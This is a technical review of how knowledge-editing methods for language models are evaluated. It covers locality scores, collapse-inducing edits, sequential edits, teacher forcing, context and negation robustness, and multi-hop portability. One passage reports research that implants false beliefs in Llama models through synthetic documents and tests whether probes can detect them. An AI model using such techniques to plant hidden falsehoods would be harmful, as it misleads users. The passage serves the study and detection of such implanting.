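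The marking method adds its own errors. Even on the 33%, the model's answer matched the expected wording only 0.5% of the time, because "MIT", for example, doesn't match "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Under the more lenient token-by-token marking, the model got 40.6% of the tokens right on questions it could answer and 37.6% on questions it couldn't. Much of the score therefore reflects fluency, since a model given "Massachusetts Institute of" will predict "Technology" whatever the question. CounterFact's comparison of two answers has a milder form of the same problem. The unedited model passed 97.6% of the time when it had the fact and 81.2% of the time when it didn't.

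Liu and colleagues then checked whether the scores respond to damage. They made the same 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT at five levels of protection for old memories, the strongest 10,000 times the weakest, and recorded how often the model's top prediction stayed the same:

| Protection of old memories | Neighbourhood score | Same top prediction | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3% | 100% | 0 |
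| Strongest | 89.7% | 95.4% | 0.015 |
| Standard | 87.7% | 76.8% | 0.431 |
| Weakest | 87.1% | 74.1% | 0.552 |

The neighbourhood score moves by 2.6 points in total, while the top prediction changes on up to a quarter of the prompts. When Liu and colleagues compared the model's ten most probable tokens rather than only the first, the overlap fell by 29 points. On zsRE, the usual score, token accuracy, rose from 38.5% before editing to 42.9% with the weakest protection, even though the top prediction stayed the same on only 29.4% of the questions.

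They also ranked ten editing methods on both datasets. If a measure captures something real about a method, the two rankings should be similar. Kendall's τ measures that similarity, with 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.82 for the measures that compare the model before and after editing, and 0.10 for the usual locality scores. The 0.10 is a little unfair to the locality scores, because half of it comes from comparing two different measures, the neighbourhood score on CounterFact and token accuracy on zsRE. The other half used exact wording on both datasets and reached only 0.28.

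But a changed top prediction doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost knowledge. A model that used to continue with "Seattle" might now continue with "the", as in "the city of Seattle". The neighbourhood score may have stayed flat partly because most of the facts survived. Liu and colleagues also judged their measures by how well these track the disturbance inside the edited layers, and a disturbance can alter the output without removing any facts. As with other locality scores, a weak editor can still score very well. WISE kept the top prediction on 97.7% of CounterFact prompts but had an efficacy of only 18.0%. I think these measures are good for detecting that something changed, but someone still has to look at what it was.

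### Single edits that wreck a model

For ordinary text, the standard measure is perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Averaging can hide damage. Suppose an edit makes the model lose one fact that appears in a 1,000-token text, so that the probability of the right word falls from 0.7 to 0.007. This adds ln 100, or 4.6, to the total negative log-probability but only 0.0046 to the average. Perplexity rises by less than half a percent, for example from 50 to 50.2.

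Averaging over edits can hide much worse damage from single edits. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) made single CounterFact edits, each to a fresh copy of the model, then measured the edited copy's perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity went above 1,000, compared with 37 to 68 for the unedited models. Single ROME edits caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama2-7B.

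Fewer than four CounterFact edits in a thousand had this effect. A random sample of 100 edits to GPT-J would miss them all about two times in three, and in a larger sample they would barely change the average. But in the worst case, GPT-J's perplexity rose from 50 to 184,391. Its accuracy on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics, fell from 75% to 52%, which is close to chance, and it could no longer predict the last word of any passage in another test.

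Even for a single edit, the locality score can be a poor guide to whether the edit damaged the model. After an edit to GPT-2 XL that reassigned an Apple product called Motion to Microsoft, locality was perfect, but perplexity was 6,275 and PIQA accuracy had fallen to 55%. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, had a locality of zero but left perplexity and PIQA accuracy almost unchanged.

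In the two GPT models, most of the dangerous edits had a common single-word subject, such as "Canada" or "Minecraft", at the start of the prompt. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had reported similar "disabling edits" and considered them a fundamental limitation of ROME. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) instead traced the problem to ROME's code, which did not use the same version of the key throughout the update formula. In these cases, the mismatch produced an enormous change to the weights. Using one version throughout lowered the highest perplexity among GPT-2 XL's collapse cases from about 26,000 to 71. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) also traced the problem to the implementation. The disabling edits had all installed their targets, so testing efficacy alone could not have exposed the fault.

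### The dropout argument of 2021

One of Christiano's objections to knowledge neurons also concerned a small average loss. In the first version of their paper, Dai and colleagues suppressed an average of 5.99 of BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons per fact, and correct answers to unrelated questions lost an average of 0.39% of their probability.

Christiano argued that this was a large loss for a model trained with dropout. In BERT, dropout sets a random 10% of certain values to zero at each training step, so that the model learns to work without them. He extrapolated from losing six neurons to losing 10% of all the neurons, and calculated that correct answers would become 50 times less probable. A model trained with dropout should still work reasonably well after losing that many, so he took the 0.39% as a sign that the knowledge neurons also did other things.

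If each group of 5.99 neurons costs 0.39% of whatever probability is left, the sum is:

- Groups in 10% of the neurons: 3,686 / 5.99 ≈ 615
- Share of the probability left: (1 − 0.0039)⁶¹⁵ ≈ 0.09

That is an 11-fold loss. A 50-fold loss would take about 1,000 groups, or 16% of the neurons. Even an 11-fold loss would be far too much for a model that is supposed to tolerate losing 10%, so the correction alone doesn't defeat the argument.

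The bigger problem is that BERT doesn't apply dropout to these neurons. In Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_bert*, a widely used implementation, each layer passes all 3,072 activations to the second matrix, which turns them back into 768 numbers, and dropout acts only on those. *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (2024) describes the same order. BERT therefore learned to work with some of those 768 numbers missing, but training never required it to work without a tenth of its MLP neurons.

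The extrapolation also depends on knowledge neurons being typical, although the search selects neurons with unusually strong effects on answers. Suppressing a random 10% of neurons might do less harm per neuron. On the other hand, a network could tolerate many small losses and then fail abruptly, in which case simple compounding would underestimate the harm. A direct control would be to suppress six other equally active neurons and check whether unrelated answers lose more or less than 0.39%. The first version of the paper has no such control.

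Doubling the activations of the same neurons also lowered the probability of unrelated answers, by 0.15%. If the neurons had been helping to produce those answers, doubling their activations should have raised that probability. Together, the two results look more like a slight general disturbance than the loss of a second function. But both are averages over about 1,700 facts, and a 0.39% average loss could mean that every answer became slightly less probable or that about one in 256 fell to zero probability.

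### A thousand edits

A loss of 0.39% matters more if it accumulates. If every edit lowered the probability of unrelated answers by that much, it would fall to about 2% of its original value after 1,000 edits. In practice, the damage from repeated editing depends heavily on the method and the facts. When Yang and colleagues made 107 ordinary CounterFact edits in a row to Llama2-7B, ROME left perplexity at 37.5, almost exactly where it started. MEMIT raised it to about 100, constrained fine-tuning to more than 2,000 and MEND to more than 44,000. With 107 facts that had caused collapses as single edits, all four methods ruined the model.

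Editing certain facts with ROME can make a model collapse suddenly, so a test of repeated editing can look fine just because it happens to include none of those facts. Correcting ROME's code removes the sudden collapses, but *Rebuilding ROME* reports that performance on other tasks still declines as the number of edits grows.

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, measured general ability after 1,000 CounterFact edits. The test was MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each, on which guessing scores about 25%. Anand edited two models of about seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The LoRA setting in this table is the more aggressive of two:

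| Model | Method | MMLU after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | No edit | 62.75% |
| Qwen2.5 | LoRA | 61.00% |
| Qwen2.5 | MEMIT | 60.50% |
| Qwen2.5 | AlphaEdit | 27.50% |
| Mistral | MEMIT | 24.25% |
| Mistral | LoRA | 21.25% |

Three of the five pairings fell to the level of guessing. Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and locality on similar subjects looked normal. A researcher using only the usual tests could not have told these three models from the two that still worked.

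Anand attributes the collapses to the published settings, but changed one of them to save computing time. MEMIT and AlphaEdit estimate the old memories from text samples, and Anand cut the number of samples from 100,000 to 20,000. A poorer estimate could have weakened the protection of those memories, although Qwen2.5 did not collapse when edited by MEMIT with the same smaller sample.

AlphaEdit's collapse also depended on the order and batch size of the edits. With the same 1,000 edits in three different orders, the final MMLU scores were 27.5%, 24.5% and 51.75%. In the first order, making the edits in batches of 200 gave 57.5%, while batches of 50 gave 22.75%. A single run can therefore make the damage look moderate or severe. A test stopped after 100 edits would have missed the collapse, because the scores for all three orders were still between 62.5% and 63.25%.

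Testing a model's abilities after every edit takes a lot of computation, so Yang and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity instead. They found that it correlated strongly with performance on other tasks, and it is good at detecting collapses, when it can rise into the thousands. Smaller rises are harder to interpret. In Anand's tests, AlphaEdit raised Qwen2.5's perplexity from 9.8 to 30.7 and reduced its MMLU score to the level of guessing, while a gentler LoRA setting raised perplexity to 29.0 and left the MMLU score unchanged at 62.75%.

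### Weighing documents against memory

The gently edited model had still changed in a way that MMLU could not detect. Many systems give a language model documents to read before it answers, and when a document contradicts what the model learned in training, the model's output has to favour one or the other. Anand tested this on 174 facts whose subjects appeared in none of the edits. For each fact, the measure was

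M = log P(document's answer) − log P(remembered answer)

If a passage names Bergen as the capital of Norway, M is positive when the model favours "Bergen" and negative when it favours "Oslo". In the unedited model, M varies widely from fact to fact. After 1,000 gentle LoRA edits, the standard deviation of M across facts had fallen by 36% on passages that contained a plain false claim. Random weight changes of the same size reduced it by only 2%.

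A smaller spread is harmless if all the values shrink in proportion, because the model would still be most confident about the same facts. Anand therefore ranked the decisions by the size of M and checked how often the most confident quarter were wrong. The error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%, so the edits had also changed which facts the model was confident about. Over the whole ranking, the edits did slightly more harm than random damage severe enough to cut the MMLU score to 37.25%, so a general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation.

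The claim that this happened without loss of accuracy needs some care. All the MMLU scores are multiples of 0.25 points, which suggests a test of 400 questions and a margin of error of nearly 5 points. The edited model may also have reached the same total by getting different questions right, and its perplexity had tripled. The 36% figure comes from a single order of edits on Qwen2.5. Anand tried three orders on Mistral, and the largest increase in ranking error was more than three times the smallest, though even the smallest was far larger than the increase from random changes.

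The effect also appeared when the models answered questions with retrieved documents. The unedited Qwen2.5 got 59.2% right, compared with 47.1% after the gentle LoRA edits and 45.4% after MEMIT. Anand made this test deliberately harsh by giving the model one correct document, one outdated one and one written to mislead for every question.

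## Does the edit survive other wordings, contexts and ways of answering?

An edit can make a model give the new answer and leave other facts unchanged, yet work only for the sentence the researcher used to make it. Christiano guessed in 2021 that edits to knowledge neurons would be brittle. An edit is brittle if it fails after a change that preserves either the question's meaning or the content of the right answer. The change can be as small as a rewording or as large as an argument in which someone disputes the new answer.

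### Rewordings and unrelated text

Rewording the prompt is the mildest test, and good editors pass it by the loosest criterion. ROME's edits, for example, nearly always carried over to reworded CounterFact prompts. Results look worse when the model has to write out its answer. *KLOD* (2026), which introduces an editing method of that name, reports such a test on 500 facts after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Four of the five edited models gave the target on at least 99.6% of the editing prompts, but on only 48% to 62% of the reworded ones. The unedited model gave it on 0.2% of the reworded prompts, so the edits caused the successes.

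Unrelated text in front of the question does much less harm. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, put random text before the prompts of a model edited with MEMIT. They counted an edit as successful if the next ten tokens contained the new answer and not the old one, and the success rate was still between 92% and 95%. This isn't surprising, because MEMIT computes its edits from prompts with miscellaneous text in front, much like those in the test.

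Removing text from a prompt can hurt recall of an edited fact more than adding text does. Some methods edit in facts from a whole passage instead of a single sentence. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that models edited this way often fail to recall a fact unless the prompt also includes the sentences that came before it in the passage. It also finds that the problem is worse for facts later in the passage.

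### How teacher forcing raises scores

Most editing studies use teacher forcing instead of letting the model write its own answer. The scorer feeds the model the correct answer's earlier words before checking each later one.

Suppose an edit is meant to change a model's answer for where a company has its headquarters from London to New York. After the edit, the model gives "London" a probability of 0.35, the highest of any token, and "New" a probability of 0.20. If the scorer supplies "New", the model gives "York" a probability of 0.95.

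| | "London" | "New York" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first word | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the second word, given the correct first | none needed | 0.95 |
| Average loss per word (lower is better) | 1.05 | 0.83 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.35 | 0.19 |

A common way to compare the new answer with the old one is to average the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability) over each answer's tokens. Here "New York" scores better than "London", so the edit counts as a success. Marking each word separately would give the edit half credit, for "York", but that isn't evidence that the edit worked, since nearly any model would predict "York" after "New". If the model writes its own answer and always picks the most probable word, it still writes "London".

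Teacher forcing inflates the scores of partly correct answers, but not of completely correct ones. If every correct word is the model's top prediction under teacher forcing, a model that always picks its top word will write the same words by itself. Teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer, which hides anything the model would have written next.

### Realistic scoring on QAEdit

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much these choices matter. Their dataset, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from the question-answering collections Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They tested each model only on questions it had answered wrongly before editing, so answers that were already correct could not raise its score, as they can with some older datasets.

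They divided an evaluation into four parts and compared the usual choice for each with a more realistic one:

- **Input.** Editing studies usually give the bare question. Yang and colleagues put a task instruction before it.
- **Generation.** They replaced teacher forcing with free generation, in which the model continues from its own words.
- **Cut-off.** Editing studies cut the answer at the length of the correct one. In the realistic version, the model writes until it produces a natural stopping point, such as a full stop or a line break.
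- **Marking.** They replaced the share of matching tokens with a right-or-wrong verdict from another language model.

The results below are for single edits to Llama-3-8B on 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a version of fine-tuning, while WISE and GRACE leave the original weights unchanged and store edits in added modules.

| Evaluation | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
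|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual set-up | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| With a task instruction | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| With free generation | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| With a language model as marker | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| With a natural stopping point | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

GRACE looks better than ROME under the usual set-up but never succeeds under the realistic one. For the other four methods, the largest drop in success comes from letting the output run until the model ends it, not from removing teacher forcing.

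Some failures at that last step occur after the model has given the right answer. Asked who received the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen but then kept repeating the name. Another answered correctly and then added irrelevant information. These are defects in a chatbot, but they show that the edit disturbed how the model ends an answer, not that it failed to install the fact. The prompt also matters. With no task instruction, FT-M scored only 20.2% when the model chose its own stopping point.

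Little of the decline comes from the choice of dataset. Averaged over methods and three models, the score on QAEdit was 95.6% in the usual set-up and 38.9% in the realistic one. The score also fell on zsRE, from 95.6% to 43.8%, and on CounterFact, from 96.5% to 55.7%. Rewording the QAEdit questions lowered the score in the realistic set-up only slightly further, to 35.1%.

Yang and colleagues highlight a similar average, 38.5% for six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% in earlier work. The 38.5% includes GRACE at 1.2% and WISE at 21.6%. The other four methods averaged 52%, so for those four it is fairer to say that about half of single edits work in practice.

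Scores were far lower after repeated edits. After 1,000 QAEdit edits, made one at a time, the average realistic score was 12.4% on Llama-2-7b-chat, 8.9% on Mistral-7b and 6.5% on Llama-3-8B. FT-M did best, averaging 40.5%, but it also ruined most answers to unrelated questions. ROME and MEMIT scored at most 0.2%. Even under the usual scoring, MEMIT reached at most 5.8% and ROME 11.4%, so realistic scoring doesn't explain their collapse.

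Other settings can prevent such a collapse. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, a modified version of MEMIT still had an efficacy of 98.2% after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers applied the edits in batches of 100, and the modified method protected the facts from earlier batches. A low score after many edits therefore depends partly on how the edits were made.

### Text that points to the old answer

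Random text hardly affects MEMIT's edits, but relevant text can. Park and colleagues built a benchmark called CHED by placing a related sentence in front of CounterFact prompts. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, the sentence may mention Jordan, one of the two sports, or something connected with them, such as FIBA, the international basketball federation. An edit succeeds only if the model's next 50 tokens contain the target and never mention the old answer. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 1,000 edits:

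| What the sentence in front mentions | No edit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 1.3% | 90.9% |
| The subject (Michael Jordan) | 1.1% | 86.4% |
| Something linked to the old answer (FIBA) | 0.9% | 72.7% |
| The old answer (basketball) | 0.4% | 46.4% |
| The target (soccer) | 40.1% | 93.6% |

The column for the unedited model matters most in the last row. Even without an edit, the model often repeats "soccer" when the sentence mentions it, so part of the 93.6% comes from copying.

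The 46.4% probably overstates the failures. If the preceding text is about Jordan playing basketball at school, and the edited model writes that he became a soccer player after giving up basketball, the test counts this as a failure even though the model gave the new fact. The sentences about linked things are also harder than typical ones, because Park and colleagues looked for words that would distract the model most. The success rate was 72.7% with rare linked words such as "FIBA", but 88.0% with common ones, which is close to the rate with no preceding sentence.

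An edit's success also depends on who is speaking. Park and colleagues tested edits by adding a sentence linked to the old answer. By the ten-token criterion, the success rate was 86.5% when the sentence came directly before the prompt and 73.9% when it was in a user's message. They suggest that training to satisfy users makes a model give more weight to what users write.

Newer methods do better. Park and colleagues' method makes each edit with distracting text in front, which raises the success rate from 46.4% to 55.4% when the sentence names the old answer. *SUIT* (2025) reports average success rates of 74.5% for MEMIT, 91.0% for AlphaEdit and 93.7% for its own method across CHED's six kinds of context. Its figure for MEMIT when the sentence names the old answer is 73.6%, far above Park and colleagues' 46.4%, so the two tests evidently differed. Still, the gap between methods suggests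 that researchers can reduce this kind of brittleness.

A high score on CHED isn't enough by itself, though. EMMET, a relative of MEMIT, scored 78.0% with the old answer in front, the best result of any method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But it also reduced the model's average score on five tests of general ability from 49.9% to 7.4%. A badly damaged model may ignore the context because it ignores most of its input.

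### The old fact is often still there

If a mention of basketball can bring back the old answer, the edit must have left some of what the model had learned about Jordan's sport. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text comes first. The text they added was an encyclopedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?". On their test set, models edited with AlphaEdit or its relative PMET returned to the old answer in up to about 70% of cases.

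That figure describes facts already known to be vulnerable, so it is not the rate for ordinary edits. Xie and colleagues built the test set by trying such text on models edited with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, and kept only the cases in which the old answer returned. Their study is better evidence about why the old answer returns, which it traces largely to attention in later layers. ROME and MEMIT leave that attention unchanged, and it can still carry information about the old answer to the end of the prompt.

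Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found more generally that many different ROME and MEMIT edits depend on a small, shared part of the edited weights. Removing that part made the original answer more probable than the target again for roughly 70% to 80% of edits they had not used to find it. These test edits came from the same ten relations as the edits used to find the shared part, so the result may not extend as well to other kinds of fact.

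Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress the old fact instead of erasing it. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' explanation that a strong enough addition at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppressing a fact may be good enough for updating a chatbot, but someone who wants to delete private information from a model needs much more evidence than a high efficacy score.

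### Negated questions

The tests so far check whether the answer stays the same when it should. A complementary test changes the meaning of the question and checks whether the answer changes too. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* does this by adding "not" to the prompt, using nine locate-then-edit methods and 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. After an edit that makes English the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, the model should no longer complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

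For AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model gave the target this often:

| Dataset | Normal prompt | Negated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% |
| zsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% |

The paper attributes this to a shortcut from the subject to the target and concludes that the field's success is largely illusory. The figures for the first three datasets are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, because the paper doesn't report results for unedited models on the negated prompts.

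Two baselines are missing. One is how often the unedited model already gives the target after "not". A model that has learned that Darrieux's mother tongue is French might well continue "is not" with "English", a natural thing to deny. The other is how often the model makes the same mistake with facts from its original training, for example by completing "The capital of France is not" with "Paris". If it did so for 70% of those facts, a rate of 73.1% would mean that edited facts behave much like any others and that the model handles negation badly. The evidence for a shortcut would be much stronger if the model made the mistake for only 5% of them.

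The paper's reverse experiment is less exposed to this problem. It used negated sentences as edits, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not English", and then tested the ordinary prompt. With AlphaEdit on CounterFact, the model gave the target answer ("English" in this example) 83.0% of the time. The unedited model's behavior can't explain that, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the target on only 1.3% of plain CounterFact prompts in the tests by Park and colleagues. So "not" had little effect during editing, as expected of methods that key an edit to the subject's name. But ordinary training on the same negated sentences might also strengthen the link between Darrieux and English, so a comparison would have to include such training.

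Wiki-Counterfact also poses a problem for the conclusion. The paper describes all nine methods as collapsing on all four datasets, but on Wiki-Counterfact the edited Llama models gave the target on only 4.2% to 8.2% of negated prompts, so adding "not" made a very large difference by the strict criterion.

The choice of dataset made less difference under a looser criterion. After AlphaEdit's edits, the target was still more probable than the old answer on 78.2% of the negated Wiki-Counterfact prompts, compared with 94.6% for CounterFact. A model with the new fact should do the opposite and favour the old answer after "is not". In many of the Wiki-Counterfact cases, some third word must have been the most probable, perhaps because the negated sentences in this dataset suit a different kind of continuation. The 4.2% therefore doesn't prove that the edited models handled the negation correctly,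 but it does show that the size of the reported failure depends heavily on the dataset and the criterion.

CounterFact prompts are unfinished statements, which are easy to negate, while zsRE prompts are questions. A question such as "What year was the Panzer 58 not commissioned?" has no sensible short answer, and a person might also respond with the year it was commissioned. The very high rate on zsRE is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.

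### True or false

Another test in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* changes only the form of the answer. The model receives the new fact as a complete statement, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and has to reply "True" or "False". A model that has the new fact should reply "True", but a shortcut from "Darrieux" to "English" would not help it choose between those answers.

Scores fell sharply on the true-or-false questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct edited with MEMIT had an efficacy of 93.4% on CounterFact, but its accuracy on these questions was 37.3%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did better, with 98.2% efficacy and 64.6% accuracy for MEMIT, and 95.6% efficacy and 76.5% accuracy for AlphaEdit.

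This test does take the unedited model into account. The accuracy excludes statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, so a model whose replies never changed would score zero. However, this rule unfairly lowers the editing methods' scores a little. Suppose an unedited model calls 20 of 100 new statements true, and after editing it calls 15 of those 20 true and the other 5 false. The 15 are excluded, but the 5 still count as failures. This could hardly explain a fall from 93.4% to 37.3% unless the model had called many of the new statements true before editing.

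The test lacks a comparison with other statements. The instructions tell the model to act as a strict fact-checker, and a model with seven billion parameters may wrongly reject many true statements that it learned in ordinary training, or accept false ones. After EMMET's edits to Qwen2.5 on MQuAKE, efficacy was only 38.2%, but accuracy was 74.1%, possibly because the edits had damaged the model so much that it replied "True" to almost anything. Adding statements that should be false would show whether this happened.

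### Ordinary learning can be brittle too

A true-or-false question differs from an editing prompt in both the form of the request and the form of the answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, show that even an unedited model can fail when the form changes. They trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, on 1,000 invented countries and their capitals, always in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". They used ordinary fine-tuning, with no search for where to store the facts.

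They compared two versions of the model. They first trained one version on other countries using only statements, and the other on the same countries using five forms, including questions, short dialogues and entries such as "Capital of A: B". They then trained both versions identically on the new facts. The table gives the share of new capitals that each version produced exactly.

| Prompt | Practice with statements only | Practice with five forms |
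|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

The version whose practice examples were all statements had nearly perfect recall when prompted in the trained wording, but none when the prompt was written as a list entry. Four times as much training on the facts did not help. Recall depended mainly on how the prompt ended. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the prompt changed little, but replacing the final colon with "is" could restore most of the answers.

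The missing capitals were already in the model. When Jang and colleagues copied the internal vector just before the answer from a run with the trained wording into a run with the list form, recall rose from zero to 96.3%. The model could also learn to respond to a new form without practising on the correct capitals. Practice on currencies gave an average of 94.4% on the two prompts that end in a colon, and practice with the wrong capitals gave 68.1%.

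Any method that teaches a model a fact through a single sentence may leave it unable to produce the fact in other forms. An edited model that fails on a new wording may therefore still have learned the fact, and the failure may not be due to the editing method.

This defence of editing has limits. Jang and colleagues used models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters and facts in a controlled format. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had learned more about such formats in its original training, already answered 60.3% of the list prompts without the extra practice. The models in the true-or-false tests are larger and were trained to follow instructions, so their training should have included many forms of request. Unfamiliar wording is therefore a less likely explanation for their failures.

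### What a fair comparison looks like

A fair test would reword the prompt, add related text or ask a true-or-false question for both edited facts and facts the model learned in training. For each edited fact, a researcher could choose a learned fact with the same relation, one that the unedited model gives on a plain prompt about as confidently as the edited model gives the edited fact. If scores for edited facts fall further than scores for learned facts, only the extra drop counts against the edit, because the rest reflects a general weakness of the model.

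Facts from the original training are a demanding standard for facts added later, because the original facts usually appeared in many different sentences. A third group, made up of the same new facts taught by ordinary fine-tuning, would help separate the faults of an editing method from the faults of learning a fact late and from little text.

The comparison matters most for severe tests. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses two prompts that cast doubt on the new answer. In the first, the writer says the answer contradicts their understanding and asks for a correction. The second contains the old fact, an apology that accepts it, and then the question again. If a model returns to the old answer after the second prompt, it may only be following the prompt, as it might if someone disputed a true fact in the same way.

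Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, come closer to a full comparison. They tried to implant 24 false facts of varying plausibility in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They did this with AlphaEdit and with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on tens of thousands of invented documents, such as articles and textbook pages, written as if the fact were true. In one test, they told the model that its recent training had contained something false and asked it to reason from first principles. In another, a second language model argued against the fact over four turns.

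AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. The models trained on documents mostly gave answers consistent with the implanted facts, even in the debate, and in some cases produced arguments to persuade the other model. Their answers were less reliably consistent with implanted claims that were blatantly false, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

To compare implanted facts with genuine ones, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and also tested 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal states to separate true statements from false ones, then tested them on subjects the classifiers had not seen. The classifiers detected most of the implanted falsehoods. With document training, however, they could not detect false facts about events after the model's original training data ended, or three of the five about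 earlier recent events. The true implanted facts were a useful control, because without them a classifier could have succeeded just by recognising anything recently added.

The comparison between the two methods was less even. AlphaEdit changes single associations, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each detailed story into one-sentence edits, while the other method used 40,000 documents per fact. They also found that variety among the documents was important for how widely a fact generalized. AlphaEdit's poor results may therefore be due to the narrow material it was given as well as to how it changes the weights.

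Variety did not make every fact robust. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

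## Does the model draw the consequences of the new fact?

A new fact should change every answer that depends on it. Someone who learns that a colleague studied in the United States, and not in Ireland as they had thought, will name a different city when asked where the colleague lived as a student, even though nobody told them the city. An edited model can pass every rewording test and still fail to change these dependent answers, because a reworded question has the same answer as the original.

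### One edit worked through

Yao and colleagues use the example of Watts Humphrey, whose university in their dataset is Trinity College in Dublin. They change it to the University of Michigan, while Niu and colleagues retell the example with Harvard. With Harvard as the target, the answers sort out roughly like this:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit | Should it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
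| In which city did Humphrey live as a student? | Dublin | Boston, or strictly Cambridge, Massachusetts | Yes |
| In which country did he study? | Ireland | United States | Yes |
| Who was his mother? | Her name | The same name | No |
| Where is Trinity College? | Dublin | Dublin | No |
| What was his job? | His job | Perhaps the same job | Unclear |
| Did he attend Trinity College? | Yes | Yes or no | Unclear |

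In the first row, Niu and colleagues give Boston as the right answer, but Harvard's main campus is across the river in Cambridge, so a strict marker could reject "Cambridge", the more accurate answer. His job is unclear because a Harvard degree makes some careers more likely but doesn't determine which one he had. The last row is unclear because people can attend two universities, and the edit doesn't specify whether he went to Harvard instead of Trinity or attended both.

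Some edits have far more consequences than others. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use "severity" to mean the number of facts that an edit should change. Giving the musician Prince another sibling affects a few facts about his family. Moving Rome from Italy to France affects the country of the Colosseum, the language of the city's residents and many other facts.

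### Aliases, reversed questions and one further step

Yao and colleagues measure portability with three tests. The first replaces the subject's name with an alias. The second reverses the question and starts from the new object. The third requires one further step, such as from Humphrey's university to the city he lived in. GPT-4 wrote the questions for the third test, and people checked them. Yao and colleagues dropped questions that relied on a second fact the model lacked, such as where the University of Michigan is, so that a model couldn't fail for that reason alone.

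These are their results for GPT-J on zsRE. IKE, an in-context editor, leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt.

| Method | Reworded question | Alias | Reversed question | One further step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-L) | 49.2% | 73.0% | 8.1% | 1.3% |
| MEND | 97.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 11.3% |
| ROME | 94.9% | 37.4% | 46.4% | 50.9% |
| MEMIT | 87.2% | 27.7% | 47.7% | 52.7% |
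| IKE | 99.9% | 88.8% | 93.0% | 55.4% |

Niu and colleagues summarize the scores as about 50% on portability, which tests questions that need one further step from the new fact, and 90% on rewordings. This fairly describes ROME and MEMIT, but MEND does much worse, falling from 98% to 11% when the question needs that further step.

With the new fact in the prompt (last row), GPT-J still answered only 55.4% of the one-step questions correctly, so ROME's 50.9% is close to what this model managed under much easier conditions. On reversed questions, ROME trails the prompt by 47 points, so the editing method is much more likely to be the cause there. Using a larger model didn't help ROME with the further step. It scored 51.0% on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters.

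Niu and colleagues set two stricter requirements and report that ROME fails both. The first is that edits to one-to-one relations should also work in reverse. If an edit makes Rome the model's answer for the capital of Canada, then Canada should be its answer when the question is which country has Rome as its capital. The second is that an edit should carry over to synonyms of the subject and object. If a model has learned that dentists treat toothaches, it should also output that they treat tooth pain.

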